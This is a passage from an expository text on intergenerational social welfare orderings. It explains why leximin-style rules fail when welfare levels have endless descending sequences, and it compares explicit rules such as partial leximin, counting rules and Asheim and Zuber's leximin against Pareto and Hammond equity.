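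The construction fails if the possible levels contain an endless descending sequence, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, … or −1, −2, −3, …. The streams 1/t and 2/t, for instance, have different codes at every threshold 1/k, so there is no lowest threshold at which they differ. Dubey and Laguzzi show that no other construction would work either, because any ordering with strict Hammond equity and monotonicity yields a non-Ramsey set when the levels contain such a sequence. They extend an earlier result of Dubey's to show the same for Hammond equity with weak Pareto.

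Their proof resembles the argument with zeros and ones but uses equity in place of anonymity. Suppose each generation has one of two possible levels, both lower than either level of any earlier generation. If an earlier generation drops to its lower level and a later one rises to its higher level, the later generation is worse off than the earlier one both before and after the change. By strict Hammond equity, this exchange is an improvement, so we can again move gains to later dates.

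The restriction therefore applies when welfare can be any real number, or any whole number with no lower limit, but not when the scale has finitely many levels. Alcantud and García-Sanz show that even on a finite scale, no numerical score can match the ordering if there are at least four levels. In a finite society, leximin does have a numerical score whenever welfare comes in whole numbers.

### What a planner can use

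Knowing only that an ordering exists doesn't tell a planner which of two policies is better. When partial leximin leaves two streams unranked, an ordering that satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond equity can favour either one.

An explicit rule must give something up.

| Rule | Compares all streams? | Rearrangements that make no difference | Pareto principle | Hammond equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
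| Maximin, by greatest lower bound | Yes | All | Monotonicity | Yes |
| Partial leximin | No | Finite ones | Strong Pareto | Yes |
| Threshold codes, for well-ordered levels | Yes | None in general | Strong Pareto | Yes |
| Counting at each level, for whole numbers with a floor | Yes | All | Weak Pareto | Yes |
| Asheim and Zuber's leximin | Yes | All | Strong Pareto for some streams only | Yes |

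The counting rule comes from *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. We compare how many generations are at the lowest level, then how many are at the next, and stop once a count is infinite in both streams. The rule ranks (1, 9, 9, …) above (2, 1, 1, …) because one generation is at level 1 in the first stream and infinitely many are in the second. But it ranks (5, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) equally because both have infinitely many generations at level 1.

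Asheim and Zuber keep full anonymity and completeness by ignoring gains to generations that have infinitely many below them. They suggest that someone who accepts leximin's extreme priority may reasonably not care about such generations. Their rule therefore ranks (1, 0, 0, …) equal to (0, 0, 0, …), and the stream 1/t equal to the stream 2/t. But if each generation is better off than the one before, each has only finitely many below it, so every gain counts.

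Their rule can also reverse the ranking that leximin gives for every finite number of generations. It ranks (0, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), because the levels in the second stream fall towards 0. But if we cut both streams off at any date, leximin ranks the second higher, because its lowest level is still above 0.

Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026), in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, give another explicit rule, which works for all welfare levels between 0 and 1. It counts the generations below 1/2, then those below 1/3, then those below 2/3, and so on through a fixed list of fractions. It is fully anonymous and counts a single generation's gain as an improvement if that generation starts below the level around which the lowest later generations settle. But because it compares the counts below 1/2 first,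 it violates Hammond equity. For example, it ranks (0, 0.6, 1, 1, …) above (0.1, 0.4, 1, 1, …), because the first has one generation below 1/2 and the second has two.

Partial leximin can rank policies whose effects end at some date. If two streams are identical from generation 50 onwards, it compares the first 49 generations by ordinary leximin, so a gain to any generation counts as an improvement if no other generation loses. It can also rank policies with permanent effects if, from some date on, no generation does worse under the policy that leximin ranks higher for the generations before that date. But if one policy benefits every odd generation forever and the other every even one, as in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …), partial leximin cannot rank them.
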